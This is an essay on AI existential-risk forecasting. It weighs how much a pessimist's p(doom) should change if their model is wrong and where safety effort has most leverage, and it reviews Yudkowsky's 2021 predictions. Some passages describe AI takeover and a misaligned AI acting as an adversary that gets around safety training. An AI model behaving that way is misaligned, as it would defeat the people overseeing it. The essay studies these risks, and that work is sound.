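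Both arguments are good, and they are compatible more often than the slogans suggest. One reader summarised Yudkowsky's advice as a preference for ideas that look likely to work, or that would work in many situations. Failing that, an idea should need only one miracle, and that miracle should be unusually likely. A researcher could follow this advice and still spend a career on a single unlikely hypothesis about how AI systems learn, as long as they kept the odds in mind.

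The conflict is real for projects that do damage if their assumptions are false. Someone might help a company move faster because today's safety methods have a 10 percent chance of working on superhuman AI. In the other 90 percent of cases, moving faster leaves everyone else less time, including people preparing for a surprise the helper never considered.

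## Whether being wrong would make survival likelier

Planning for an error in your model is only worthwhile if the error would probably help. In early 2023 the hosts of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless asked Yudkowsky whether AI could still turn out well. "It looks like me being wrong," he answered, adding that he saw basically no hopeful outcomes on his own model. But he said that being wrong probably wouldn't be enough, because someone building a rocket for the first time will make mistakes, but it would be surprising if a mistake sent the rocket twice as high on half the fuel.

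If he is right, the chance of survival when the model is wrong (s_out) is low. Pessimists could then doubt their model a fair amount and still give an extreme estimate.

### The rocket argument

Yudkowsky was talking off the cuff, so the argument needs some filling in:

1. Nobody has ever aligned a superhuman AI, so everyone who thinks about how to do it, including Yudkowsky, is wrong about something.
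2. A rocket flies only if a great many things are right at once, and an aligned superhuman AI is the same.
3. When so much has to be right, a mistake is far more likely to cause a failure than to make the task easier.
4. People will survive only if alignment is much easier than Yudkowsky thinks.
5. So although he is wrong about something, people will probably die anyway.

He made a similar point about computer security. If the people writing an operating system have heard of security but doubt that it's very hard, he puts their chance of producing a secure system at effectively zero.

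None of this means that errors would make survival less likely. If someone gives survival a 0.5 percent chance when their model is right, an error could lower that chance by at most half a percentage point but could raise it by more than 99 points. Yudkowsky said later in the interview that he might be wrong in a way that made the problem much easier, and that he wouldn't keep fighting if he had literally no hope. The dispute is therefore about how often errors would help, and by how much.

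Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put his own p(doom) at about 5 percent, thought Yudkowsky had made a more basic mistake. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope (2023) wasn't sure whose errors the remark was about. People who think alignment is easy should worry more when they find they are wrong about something. But nearly all of Yudkowsky's beliefs point towards doom, so finding that some are false should make him more hopeful. The only exception Pope could imagine was if Yudkowsky had started by giving humanity a one in a million chance, found the arguments encouraging, and raised it to one in 10,000, but nothing else Yudkowsky says about AI suggests this.

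Pope is right that survival is likelier if the pessimist is wrong, but it could still be unlikely. For example, the pessimist's estimate of the chance of survival could rise tenfold, from 0.5 percent to only 5 percent.

### Builders and critics

One reader of Pope's essay objected that people who judge a technical project in advance can easily be too pessimistic. They list the problems that might come up and try to think of a solution to each. Somebody might realise that the heat of re-entry will destroy a spaceship, but not that engineers could invent ceramic tiles to withstand it, and so overestimate the difficulty of spaceflight.

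Another reader took Yudkowsky to mean that builders rarely solve a problem by accident. It would have been surprising, for example, if Thomas Edison had picked tungsten for his light bulb's filament without thinking hard about it, and the change to tungsten actually took decades. A commenter on Pope's essay defends Yudkowsky similarly, on the grounds that engineers are usually disappointed when a design doesn't work as planned, which suggests that their plans are too optimistic. If AI companies are the engineers, their safety plans will probably go worse than they expect.

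The objector replied that this explains only half the analogy, because Yudkowsky was assessing whether anyone would solve the problem. Pope had made a similar argument, comparing Yudkowsky to an outside commentator who calls the rocket doomed. If the commentator is wrong about how rockets work, a successful flight should be more likely.

The reader who had brought up Edison mostly agreed. Yudkowsky argues from the fact that builders usually find things harder than they expected to the claim that things are rarely easier than *he* expects. But outside observers overestimate difficulties fairly often. This reader wished Yudkowsky had said which kind of expertise he meant, since people who are good at making AI capable may not be good at making it do what they want.

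I think this defeats the argument as Yudkowsky put it. A mistake in a design will usually cause a failure, but that doesn't mean a mistake in someone's criticism of the design will. A weaker argument survives. As a third reader pointed out, a rocket can still crash for reasons that a mistaken critic never thought of, so answering one objection removes only one way to fail.

Real rockets also do better than the analogy suggests. After SpaceX's first Falcon 1 crashed, The Space Review counted the first orbital launch attempts of 48 rocket families and found 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures. Every team was presumably wrong about something, but they could test engines on the ground and learn from earlier rockets, and after a crash somebody could usually try again.

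One critic thought Yudkowsky was wrong even if the comparison with rockets holds, and asked how much harder a first flight would be if nobody had tested a rocket of similar size. The critic would call a 10 percent increase in cost a real but manageable difficulty, and a doubling a problem. The analogy can't provide the size of the increase, which is needed to get from "first attempts are hard" to a value for s_out.

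### Whether AI is anything like a rocket

Pope also doubted that rockets are a useful comparison, because machine learning tolerates changes that would destroy a rocket:

- Developers can double the size of a model or its training data, change nothing else, and usually get something that works. A rocket might explode if somebody doubled its fuel tanks at random.
- They can swap neighbouring layers of a neural network with little loss of performance. Swapping a fuel tank for a stabilising fin would end the flight.
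- They can measure how training on a task changed a model's numbers, then add that change to another version of the model to improve it at the task, or subtract it to make the model worse.
- They can join parts of different models without any retraining.

Larger models also learn faster and are more robust. Pope compared the field to quantum mechanics, where people go wrong if they rely on what they know about bouncing balls.

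When someone else used one of these examples, a critic answered that the rocket analogy was about alignment, not capability. They said engineers who randomly double a number used for navigation, such as the thrust in a manoeuvre, won't reach the Moon. This is a good answer. A model that still writes working code after somebody swaps two of its layers has kept its abilities, but that tells us very little about what it would use them for. The person who gave the example replied that machine learning has produced enough strange results to make any intuition borrowed from other fields suspect. That's fair too, but it undermines hopeful analogies as much as gloomy ones.

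Pope's argument about security concerns the aims of AI more directly. Attackers adapt to computer defences, so a defence that blocks 99 percent of new attacks soon blocks almost none, but a training process doesn't adapt in this way. Pope considers the problem nearly solved if a training method produces decent values 99 percent of the time, since developers could train several models and have them check one another. He also pointed out that any decent person would behave badly under enough pain or starvation, yet we don't conclude that nobody has good values.

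Pope's critics replied that if training went wrong, the AI would be the attacker. They argued that a safety method might work only because current systems aren't thinking about it. One commenter asked whether the techniques that keep a chatbot from offending people would also keep an AI biologist from accidentally killing patients. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but thought developers should focus on never creating one, which he expected to be much easier than Yudkowsky did.

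The underlying disagreement is about how precise developers have to be. If many different training methods would produce an AI that people can live with, a pessimist who is wrong about the details could easily be wrong about the outcome. If only a few would, most of the pessimist's errors wouldn't change the outcome. Pope has good reasons to doubt that developers need as much precision as rocket engineers, but his examples don't establish that many methods would work.

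### What the error is in

People who argue about whether an error would make survival more likely often have different errors in mind. The error could be in a premise of the argument for doom, in a method that is supposed to make AI safe, or in the whole way the pessimist thinks about the problem.

If a premise in the argument for doom is false, survival tends to be more likely, since there is one less reason to expect doom. How much more likely depends on what else supports the conclusion. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a round-up of reviews, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with about 90 percent of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He rejected some steps of its reasoning but thought there were more than enough reasons for its conclusions. If he is right, several of the book's arguments could be wrong without making survival any more likely.

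Suppose there are three arguments for doom, any one of which would be enough, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 49 percent, but the chance that all three are wrong is only 0.8 percent. So if the pessimist has made a mistake somewhere, the chance that the whole case for doom fails is less than 2 percent. That rises to about 11 percent if there is also a 5 percent chance that all three arguments rest on the same false assumption, perhaps that training can't give an AI reasonably good aims. Pessimists who say their conclusion is overdetermined should therefore check whether their arguments share an assumption.

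(Strictly, a false premise that the estimate never depended on isn't a model error. Leaving such premises out makes e smaller and s_out larger, and hardly changes the total chance of survival.)

Being wrong about some premises would change the odds of survival more than being wrong about others. One researcher compared their own list of disagreements with Yudkowsky to Paul Christiano's. Both lists included the complaints that Yudkowsky slides from "this approach doesn't obviously solve alignment" to "nobody can solve alignment in time", and that he underrates what people can learn from attempts that aren't yet dangerous. If the first complaint is right, he is making the heat-shield mistake again, and it would affect his view of nearly every proposal. By contrast, if he is wrong about how an AI would defeat humanity, people might still die by some other means.

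A flaw in a safety method usually makes survival less likely. Developers use the methods they believe in, and if they choose the most promising of ten, they will tend to pick one whose merits they have overestimated. They may also take risks they would have avoided without the method. The rocket analogy works best for this kind of error. But a pessimist already expects these methods to fail, so their failure isn't a model error and has no bearing on s_out, though it should worry someone like Pope much more.

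Sometimes a method works better than anyone expected. One participant in the heat shield discussion thought this had already happened with pretraining from human feedback, in which people's preferences shape a model from the start of its training instead of only at the end. They believed this kind of alignment would improve as models became more capable, which had made them much more optimistic. Another participant disagreed but didn't want to argue about it there. If the optimist was right, the pessimists were relying on a false premise about what training can do.

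The pessimists' whole way of thinking could also be wrong. "Goals", "optimisation" and "superintelligence" may be poor concepts for describing the systems that people will build. According to a remark published with *Transcript*, a written record of a follow-up interview with Yudkowsky, this is no reason for comfort, because a problem doesn't solve itself by being weirder than you expected and "almost all sets of actions still don't lead to the outcomes you want".

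This is true of rockets and of most things that engineers build. But the claim that nearly every course of action ends badly is one of the pessimists' main beliefs about AI, so if they suppose that their whole way of thinking has failed, they need some other reason to keep believing it. Without one, survival becomes much likelier than 1 percent, because a figure that low needs strong arguments and they have given up theirs. Survival still isn't assured, because they have also lost much of their guidance about how to make AI safe.

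### What to believe without the model

Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, thinks nobody can foresee the effects of a technology like AI. Nobody predicted what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and he thinks people were still right to go ahead with them. He suspects that long arguments about the future make people gloomier because destruction is much easier to imagine than a complicated society that holds together. He called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other particular future, and wanted humanity to go ahead with AI.

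In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) accused Tyler Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and hardly anyone would find that uncertainty reassuring.

Alexander tried to improve Cowen's argument by suggesting that the chance of extinction might be low because none of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone. But one could also say that about a dozen human ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species, which then wiped them out. The first comparison gives a risk near 0 percent and the second a risk near 100. One of Alexander's readers doubted that intelligence has such a simple effect, since chimpanzees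 are much cleverer than mice but couldn't exterminate them. Many such comparisons are possible, and Alexander thinks choosing between them is as hard as answering the original question.

Extinction doesn't have a 1 percent chance just because it is one of a hundred futures we can list. If aliens came to Earth, they might want to study us, convert us to their religion, or buy uranium and leave, but imagining more peaceful motives wouldn't make them less dangerous.

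Alexander says that if you know nothing about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50 percent, and that you need an argument for any other number. His own estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction was 33 percent.

He was arguing against people who feel safe, but his rule constrains extreme estimators just as much. A pessimist who sets the model aside and claims to know nothing else has to put s_out at about 50 percent. A figure of 5 percent would need its own argument, and the rocket analogy isn't strong enough.

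Even 50 percent depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing could give equal chances to extinction, a permanent loss of control, and survival with people still in charge, which would put survival at 33 percent. Another of Pope's readers compared AI to a bear that gets into your house. People imagine the bear will kill them, and it might, but it may well just eat some snacks and fall asleep on the couch. Someone who lists more of these harmless outcomes will estimate a higher chance of survival.

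Others think the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts a catastrophe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say their work will destroy the world. On this view, if the case for doom contains so little evidence, people should go back to treating AI like any other powerful invention, and s_out might be 95 percent or more.

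The complaint about evidence is a reason to make e larger, but the burden of proof doesn't determine s_out. A court that acquits someone because the prosecution had no evidence hasn't shown that the chance of guilt is zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people and used this as a reason to oppose precautions. In an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), a hypothetical doctor warns a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an untested drug. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor was wrong to worry about that dose, but the patient would be foolish to assume that every larger dose is safe.

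People who discard one model of AI still know something about the subject, and they can ask what people who never accepted that model believe. Pope's p(doom) of about 5 percent implies about a 95 percent chance of survival. Alexander's 33 percent needs adjusting because it may include some chance that Yudkowsky is right. If he gave that a 20 percent chance and thought it would mean certain extinction, his estimate for the remaining cases would be about a 16 percent risk of extinction, or about an 84 percent chance of survival.

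A pessimist shouldn't simply copy these numbers. Pope is confident because he thinks Yudkowsky is wrong in specific ways that make survival likelier, but s_out also has to cover errors too small to prevent doom, and worlds where AI obeys its owners and they use it as a weapon. Still, someone who supposes their model is wrong and then gives survival only a 5 percent chance has probably kept relying on most of the model.

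### How much the choice matters

Suppose a pessimist thinks their model has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and gives survival a 0.5 percent chance if the model is right. Worlds where the model is right then contribute 0.45 percentage points to the total chance of survival, whatever value the pessimist gives s_out, and worlds where it is wrong contribute the rest.

| Survival if the model is wrong (s_out) | Total chance of survival | P(doom) | Share of the hope that error supplies |
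|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95% | about 99% | 53% |
| 26% | 3.05% | about 97% | 85% |
| 50% | 5.45% | about 94.5% | 92% |
| 95% | 9.95% | about 90% | 95% |

The 26 percent figure comes from assuming that 60 percent of possible errors are in a single premise and leave a 10 percent chance of survival, while the other 40 percent are in the whole way of thinking and leave a 50 percent chance. Those proportions are guesses, but this kind of mixture seems more reasonable than treating every error as a small one.

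Raising s_out, the chance of survival if the model is wrong, from 5 to 50 percent raises the total chance of survival from about 1 percent to about 5.5 percent, and p(doom) is no longer extreme. The pessimist hasn't learned anything new about AI or become less sure of the model. To return to a p(doom) of 99 percent with s_out at 50 percent, they would have to cut the chance that the model is wrong from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

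## Where extra effort changes the outcome

If survival is fairly likely when the pessimist is wrong, most of the remaining hope comes from model error. But extra effort adds nothing in worlds where people would survive anyway, so knowing where most of the hope comes from doesn't settle where to work.

Leverage therefore needs its own formula. A project changes the chance of survival by

gain = (1 − e)·Δs_in + e·Δs_out

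Here Δs_in is how much the project raises the chance of survival if the estimator's model is right, and Δs_out is how much the project raises that chance if the model is wrong. This formula is easy to confuse with the one for hope, which is almost the same but has s_in and s_out in place of Δs_in and Δs_out. However, s_out can be large even if the project doesn't change it, in which case Δs_out is zero.

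### The logistic success curve

To use the formula, a pessimist has to guess how much the same effort would change the chance of survival in each kind of world. The usual tool is the logistic success curve, an S-shaped curve that converts log odds into a chance of success. It appears in Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue for MIRI, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. One character runs a drone company and hasn't thought about security. Coral, a security expert, puts the odds against his building a secure system at 1,000,000 to 1. Tactful advice might improve those odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1 against, but his chance of success would still round to 0.0 percent. Coral would rather help a project that starts with a 15 percent chance. Multiplying its odds by five would raise that to about 47 percent.

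For small steps there is a simple rule. If p is the chance of survival, a small step in log odds changes it by about

p(1 − p) × the size of the step

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at even odds, 0.13 at 15 percent and about 0.005 at half a percent. So work that raises the odds by a tenth lifts a 50 percent chance to 52.4 percent, but lifts a 0.5 percent chance only to 0.55. (The rule uses natural logarithms. In bits each factor would be about 30 percent smaller, which doesn't affect any comparison.)

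Coral uses the curve to argue that people should give up on projects they can't save. But Yudkowsky later measured dignity in log odds so that small improvements at the bottom of the curve would count.

Amber then suggests that they assume everything Coral says is false, since Amber can only win if it is. Coral objects, as Yudkowsky did again in his April Fools' post, that such assumptions accumulate. Amber has a better case than Coral admits, because a step along the curve could be worth 50 times as much in a world where Coral is wrong. But Amber can't choose which world she is in, so she has to multiply that benefit by the chance that Coral is wrong and compare the result with what she could do if Coral is right.

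### The same hope and opposite advice

Two people could put p(doom) at 97 percent, get 83 percent of their remaining hope from model error, and still need opposite advice.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is wrong (e) | 5% | 10% |
| Worlds where it is wrong | All at even odds | 2 points safe whatever anyone does, 1 point at even odds, 7 points doomed for another reason |
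| Survival through error | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Survival with the model right | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of the hope that error supplies | 83% | 83% |
| Gain per step if the model is wrong | 0.0125 | 0.0025 |
| Gain per step on the mainline | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

In case A, every model-failure world is at the steepest point of the curve, so a step there gains 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.0125. A step on the mainline gains 0.95 × 0.0053, or about 0.0050. This person should aim at the worlds where they are wrong, because the same work does about two and a half times as much good there.

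The person in case B is twice as likely to be wrong but can do less about it. Two of their ten percentage points might be worlds where ordinary training makes AI safe without much effort. The seven doomed points might be worlds where alignment is easy and somebody uses an obedient AI as a weapon that nobody can stop. Effort can change the outcome only in the remaining point, so a step gains 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.0025, half as much as on the mainline. Case B's pessimist should work on the problem as they see it, even though most of their hope comes from the chance that they are wrong.

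You therefore can't get the right advice by asking someone how likely survival is if they're wrong. In case B the answer is 25 percent, which sounds promising. Putting that average into the curve gives a gain of 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.019, which is seven and a half times too high. The correct average over a set of worlds is

s(1 − s) − V

where s is the average chance of survival and V is the variance of that chance from one world to another. The more the worlds differ, the less there is to do. If some are perfectly safe and the rest are hopeless, V equals s(1 − s) and the gain is zero.

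The mainline figure needs the same correction. It depends on people having roughly a half-percent chance in every mainline world. Suppose instead that the half percent consists of a few worlds where a secret team, like the one Soares imagined, has already solved alignment. Then nobody outside that team can improve the odds, and case B's pessimist should go back to the one open point.

A project that helps in one kind of world may do harm in the other. For example, improving a company's safety methods might gain a step if the pessimist is wrong, but also speed up AI and lose half a step if the pessimist is right. The project is still worth 0.0100 in case A, but in case B the gain and loss cancel exactly.

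### When a step costs more on the mainline

So far we have assumed that a year of work moves the log odds equally far in every world. That is probably false on Yudkowsky's model. If experiments on weak systems reveal little about strong ones, people working on the mainline problem can't easily tell whether they are making progress. If their effort moves the log odds only a fifth as far, the mainline gain drops from 0.0050 to 0.0010, and the comparison in case B reverses again, because work on its single open point still gains 0.0025.

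The break-even ratio in case B is one half. Hardly anyone can compare two kinds of research precisely enough to know which side of that ratio they fall on, so the person in case B has no firm advice to follow. The advice in case A is more robust, because mainline effort would have to move the log odds two and a half times as far as other effort before it was the better choice.

A fivefold difference in the effort required wouldn't be unusual. The essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* allows for a much wider range, and it makes an exception for problems that might not be solvable at all, such as teleportation, which the laws of physics may forbid. Even if alignment is possible in principle, needing 200 years to solve it is much the same as its being impossible if the deadline is in ten.

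Both cases assume that somebody builds superhuman AI, but mainline work can also aim at a lasting halt. If a pessimist gives a halt a 2 percent chance, raising its log odds by one step gains about 0.019, more than any figure in the table. One more campaigner probably does less to the odds of a treaty between great powers than one more researcher does to a small technical field. Even so, campaigning falls behind technical work in case A's failure worlds only if the same effort moves the log odds less than about two thirds as far, and behind technical work on the mainline only if it moves them less than about a quarter as far.

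### Whether many worlds are open

Some people doubt that we can influence much of the future. Justis, an editor of AI safety research, wrote *Optimism, AI risk, and EA blind spots* while deciding where to give a tenth of his income. He used an estimate of only about 6 percent for the chance that AI destroys the world. He saw "broad swathes" of possible worlds where the problem never comes up or solves itself, and others where humanity is already doomed. He thought it was optimism bias to presume that we live in a world between these, where human effort would be enough to prevent disaster.

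His reasons were partly technical. Alignment might be impossible, and engineers rarely succeed at the first attempt. He also doubted that anyone could slow a technology with so much money behind it, or get all the major governments and AI companies to adopt a solution. He still estimated the value of AI work using fairly generous figures, with a 10 percent chance of finding a good intervention, a 10 percent chance of carrying it out, and a 10 percent cut in the risk if it worked. That would save 480,000 lives on average, out of 8 billion. He thought the Against Malaria Foundation saves a life for about $4,000, so the AI work would be at least as cost-effective if it cost no more than $1.92 billion in total. He chose malaria prevention because he considered the 10 percent figures too optimistic.

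Commenters found it strange that he saw a 94 percent chance that the problem was trivial or absent, but thought it almost impossible to solve otherwise. "Very few problems have such a bimodal nature," one wrote. Another asked how he could rule out a danger that would be fatal by default but that 1,000 researchers could remove in ten years. He had first put the chance of success, given a real problem, at about 1 in 10,000. After the criticism he raised it to 1 in 1,000. He said the two figures felt about equally plausible, which makes his estimate weak evidence against a problem of intermediate difficulty.

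Someone can agree with much of Justis's picture and still find plenty to do. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefit of working on it should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources people put in. Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 100 to 100 million years of researchers' time to solve, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. Doubling the total effort then has about a 5 percent chance of making the difference, wherever in the range the field starts. In the other 95 percent of worlds the doubling changes nothing, so Justis would be right that most worlds are closed. But 5 percent is a large return when everybody's life is at stake. Even for a pessimist who finds this picture plausible only in the 10 percent of worlds where their model is wrong, the doubling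 adds half a percentage point to the chance of survival, which is a sixth of the whole remaining hope at a p(doom) of 97 percent.

This picture is also an alternative to the logistic curve. It gives the same gain for each doubling anywhere inside the range, while the logistic curve gives smaller gains towards the bottom. Coral says only that the curve "often" applies. If difficulty on the mainline is as uncertain as in the example, mainline work is worth more than case A or B implies. An extreme estimator would reply that they aren't that uncertain, because they think they know the difficulty lies far beyond anything the field can manage. That claim is part of the model under dispute.

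### Planning for an early or a late arrival

People have written in more detail about a related question, whether to plan for superhuman AI arriving soon or late. In 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* whether he should act as if it would arrive soon because fewer people would have worked on safety by then.

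*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post on the Substack of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, shows how adding leverage can reverse a decision. In its example, a person is considering a master's degree in public policy that would take up 2027 and 2028 and make them 40 percent more effective each year from 2029 through 2036. The post uses an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, that 15 percent of the importance of decisions about AI falls before 2029, 25 percent from 2029 through 2032, 20 percent from 2033 through 2036, and the rest later. Through 2036, the degree scores 63 (1.4 × 45) and going straight to work scores 60. The post then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because few people are working on the problem and it's clearer which companies and officials to approach, and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third.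 With the weights rescaled to add up to 100, the degree scores 61 and going straight to work scores 87.

According to the post, the multipliers may be "totally wrong", since they come from an internal survey on a slightly different question. But a tripling is much more than the result requires, because any multiplier above 1.2 for the early years would favour skipping the degree.

Extra effort can sometimes do more good if advanced AI arrives later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each date, it multiplies how much people could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by how valuable the future would be without one. That future could still be bad, for example if a few people seize power. One researcher estimated that its value would be 29 percent higher for 2035 than for 2027,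 and another estimated 54 percent. People who can start useful work today may still do best to plan for 2027, because they could reduce the risk by enough to outweigh this difference. Donors probably do better to plan for a date closer to 2035, since new projects need time before they can spend large sums well.

The pessimist can borrow two things from this. The first is an adjustment for the value of success, since the gain formula treats every survival as equally good. If AI is easy to control, people may survive under a permanent dictatorship, which makes some model-failure worlds less valuable to save. On Forethought's numbers, that kind of correction is modest. In case B, it would change the advice only if model-failure worlds were worth more than twice as much as mainline ones. The second is the researchers' warning that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

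Leverage also depends on who is acting or what money is being spent, as well as on the world. A machine-learning engineer may change the odds a lot in worlds where current training methods carry over to stronger systems, and hardly at all in worlds where only a treaty would help. The ratio that case B puts at one-fifth therefore differs from person to person.

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists considerations for focusing on early or late AI arrival, including one that depends on p(doom). If you think doom is unlikely, most of the danger may lie in unusually early arrivals, which favors preparing for those. If you think doom is nearly certain, survival may require a late arrival, and work aimed at one could do more good. Both conclusions follow from the logistic curve, on which extra effort changes the chance of survival most when the odds are near even. Early arrival brings the optimist's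 odds closer to even, and late arrival does the same for the pessimist's.

The comparison breaks down in one respect, because there is no set date by which we will know whether the pessimists' model is true. If AI hasn't automated its own research by the end of 2027, everyone will know, and the people who planned for 2027 can turn to 2035. Some parts of the pessimists' model may fail early and visibly, but on their account the decisive test kills everyone. A field that puts off mainline work until the model is confirmed may therefore never get the chance to do it.

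Forethought also points out that when danger arrives slowly, governments and philanthropists have more time to respond, so the world may cope without any particular group's help. The same applies to many model-failure worlds. If accidents in those worlds give plenty of warning, thousands of new people will start working on safety, and a pessimist's early work may only replace some of what they would have done. Δs_out should therefore count only the difference the pessimist makes.

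### If everybody takes the same advice

The leverage argument applies to one additional person choosing what to work on. If a whole field follows it in case A, nobody works on the mainline scenario, which the same people consider 95 percent likely. Some mistakes in that scenario might be easy to avoid, but nobody would be looking for them.

Whether this matters depends on diminishing returns. Research usually has them, because the first people take the easiest problems. By contrast, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of clearing a backyard full of trash, where each worker hauls away about as much as the one before. If safety research were like that, everybody should do whatever has the highest leverage.

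Suppose each doubling of the number of people on a problem moves the log odds by the same amount, and the overall change in survival stays small. The best way to divide people between problems is then in proportion to the gains per step. In case A, the gains are 0.0125 for model-failure worlds and 0.0050 for the mainline, a ratio of 5 to 2, so a field of 700 people should have 500 working on model-failure worlds and 200 on the mainline. If 690 people followed the leverage argument and worked on model-failure worlds, leaving 10 on the mainline, the next person would do about 28 times as much good on the mainline as on model-failure worlds.

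In Case B, a field should put two thirds of its people on the mainline if effort moves the odds equally far on both problems, but only about 29 percent if mainline effort moves them a fifth as far. The best choice for one person flips between those two assumptions, while a field keeps a large group on both problems either way. If the assumptions seem equally likely, the field should put about 55 percent of its effort on the mainline. It can divide its work sensibly without settling which assumption is right, as long as it doesn't put everyone on one problem.

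Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should work early and prioritise risks that might come early, because more people will join later and each will add less. When he posted the paper to a forum, he used AI as his main example. He thought the field might be neglecting scenarios where AI comes soon. He considered these relatively unlikely, but nobody would have time to address them later. If pessimists all plan around being wrong, they could similarly neglect the scenario they think most likely.

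There may be no easy progress left on the mainline, though. MIRI's long technical effort suggests that the easy technical results have already been found or never existed. If any easy progress remains, it is more likely to be in the newer political work.

Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that safety researchers had focused too much on "overly optimistic worlds", and that desperate ones deserve attention because "that's where a lot of the risk lives". He may well be right that desperate worlds are neglected, but the worlds with most of the risk, like those with most of the hope, aren't necessarily the ones where people can reduce it. For someone whose p(doom) is 20 percent, the riskier worlds are usually nearer to even odds, so risk is a fair guide to where effort can change the outcome, but someone at 97 percent who followed the same guide would mostly work on worlds where they expect to fail.

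Dividing the work is also harder than calculating the best split. No funder controls the whole budget, so each has to guess how the others will respond. A large grant for mainline research, for example, may persuade a smaller donor to stop funding it. Researchers face the same problem, because too many may switch to the mainline if they all notice at once that it is neglected. Regular public counts of how many people are working on each problem would help. Most people are also suited to only a few kinds of work, which would limit how many switch.

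## How the pessimists' model has fared since 2021

The best way to divide safety work depends on e, the chance that the pessimists' model is wrong. One way to estimate e is to check their earlier claims. In the September 2021 chat-room discussion, Yudkowsky made several claims about where AI was heading, and Soares made another in a note that became its preface. Five years later, some have held up, some look wrong and two are still open.

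| Claim in 2021 | By late 2026 | Verdict | Direction of any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability needs a less elaborate design than Yudkowsky once thought, and grows fast with computing power | Larger models of the same broad kind do long programming and research tasks | Held | His earlier mistake pointed towards danger |
| AI might spend a while above human level in some ways without running away | Research agents are useful, and no runaway has begun | Held so far | None yet |
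| GPT-3 doesn't scale, and AGI would look more like MuZero | The leading systems are language models, with reinforcement learning added | Half failed | Safety |
| "Good" programming is almost full AGI (Soares) | AI does programming that would take a team weeks, but can't replace researchers | Probably failed | Safety |
| Interpretability will yield too little, too late | Researchers can detect some bad signs inside a model but can't rule out hidden aims | Undecided | Safety, if it fails |
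| Restraints trained into weak systems won't carry over to much stronger ones | Restraints often hold and sometimes break, and nobody has run the decisive test | Undecided | Safety, if it fails |

Six claims are a small sample, and five of them come from one man's chat room messages. Anyone who selects claims today knows how things turned out, and a different selection could raise or lower the man's score.

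An extreme estimate also depends mostly on the two undecided claims. Yudkowsky could be wrong about GPT-3 and still be right that people will lose control of superhuman AI. The record is therefore better evidence of how much to trust his forecasts than of whether his model is true. But lower trust can still change an estimate. Suppose an estimate needs three independent beliefs to be true. If the pessimist is 99 percent sure of each, e, the chance that at least one is false, is about 3 percent. If a few missed forecasts persuade them to be only 95 percent sure of each, e is about 14 percent. If the odds of survival are even when the model is wrong, their p(doom) can then be at most 93 percent.

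### Simple systems and more computing power

In his remark about simple designs, Yudkowsky admitted that he had found it "very unpleasantly surprising" how little complexity a system needed before it began to generalise. He had once debated runaway self-improvement with the economist Robin Hanson, and by 2021 he thought events had gone further in his own direction than he had argued.

Pope expected errors in a pessimist's beliefs to be good news, but this one suggested that dangerous AI would take less work to build.

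More hopefully, if more computing power was enough to make AI very capable, that could happen before any AI started rewriting itself. Yudkowsky now found it more plausible that people would have "not-superintelligent" AGI for a while, though he wasn't sure this would help.

Something like that period seems to have arrived. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that one tester had used the model to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, which would have taken engineers weeks. In the model's *System Card* (2026), a document about safety tests, Anthropic wrote that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI.

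The period may not last long. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites a later estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic could no longer confidently deny a speedup that large.

Soares's claim has fared worse. He wrote that good programming and theorem proving were "a hair's breadth away from full AGI", and that bad versions didn't count. If the code migration counts as good programming, the gap was larger than he claimed. He could answer that the programming still isn't good enough, and "good" is vague enough to allow this.

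### GPT-3 and MuZero

An anonymous participant in the 2021 conversation thought no amount of computing power would make GPT kill everyone. Yudkowsky replied that other systems did scale with computing power, and named MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and video games without being told the rules. MuZero plans by searching through possible moves, so it can use extra computing power to search further. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, used roughly the same amount of computation for every word, however hard the question was. This is probably what Yudkowsky meant by saying that GPT-3 "doesn't scale", since in the same conversation he worried about how quickly simple systems improved with more computing power.

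The leading systems of 2026 are language models, so he was wrong about the kind of AI. But developers have since trained these models with reinforcement learning and let them reason at length before they answer, which lets them use more computing power on harder problems. He was right that AGI candidates would need a feature like this.

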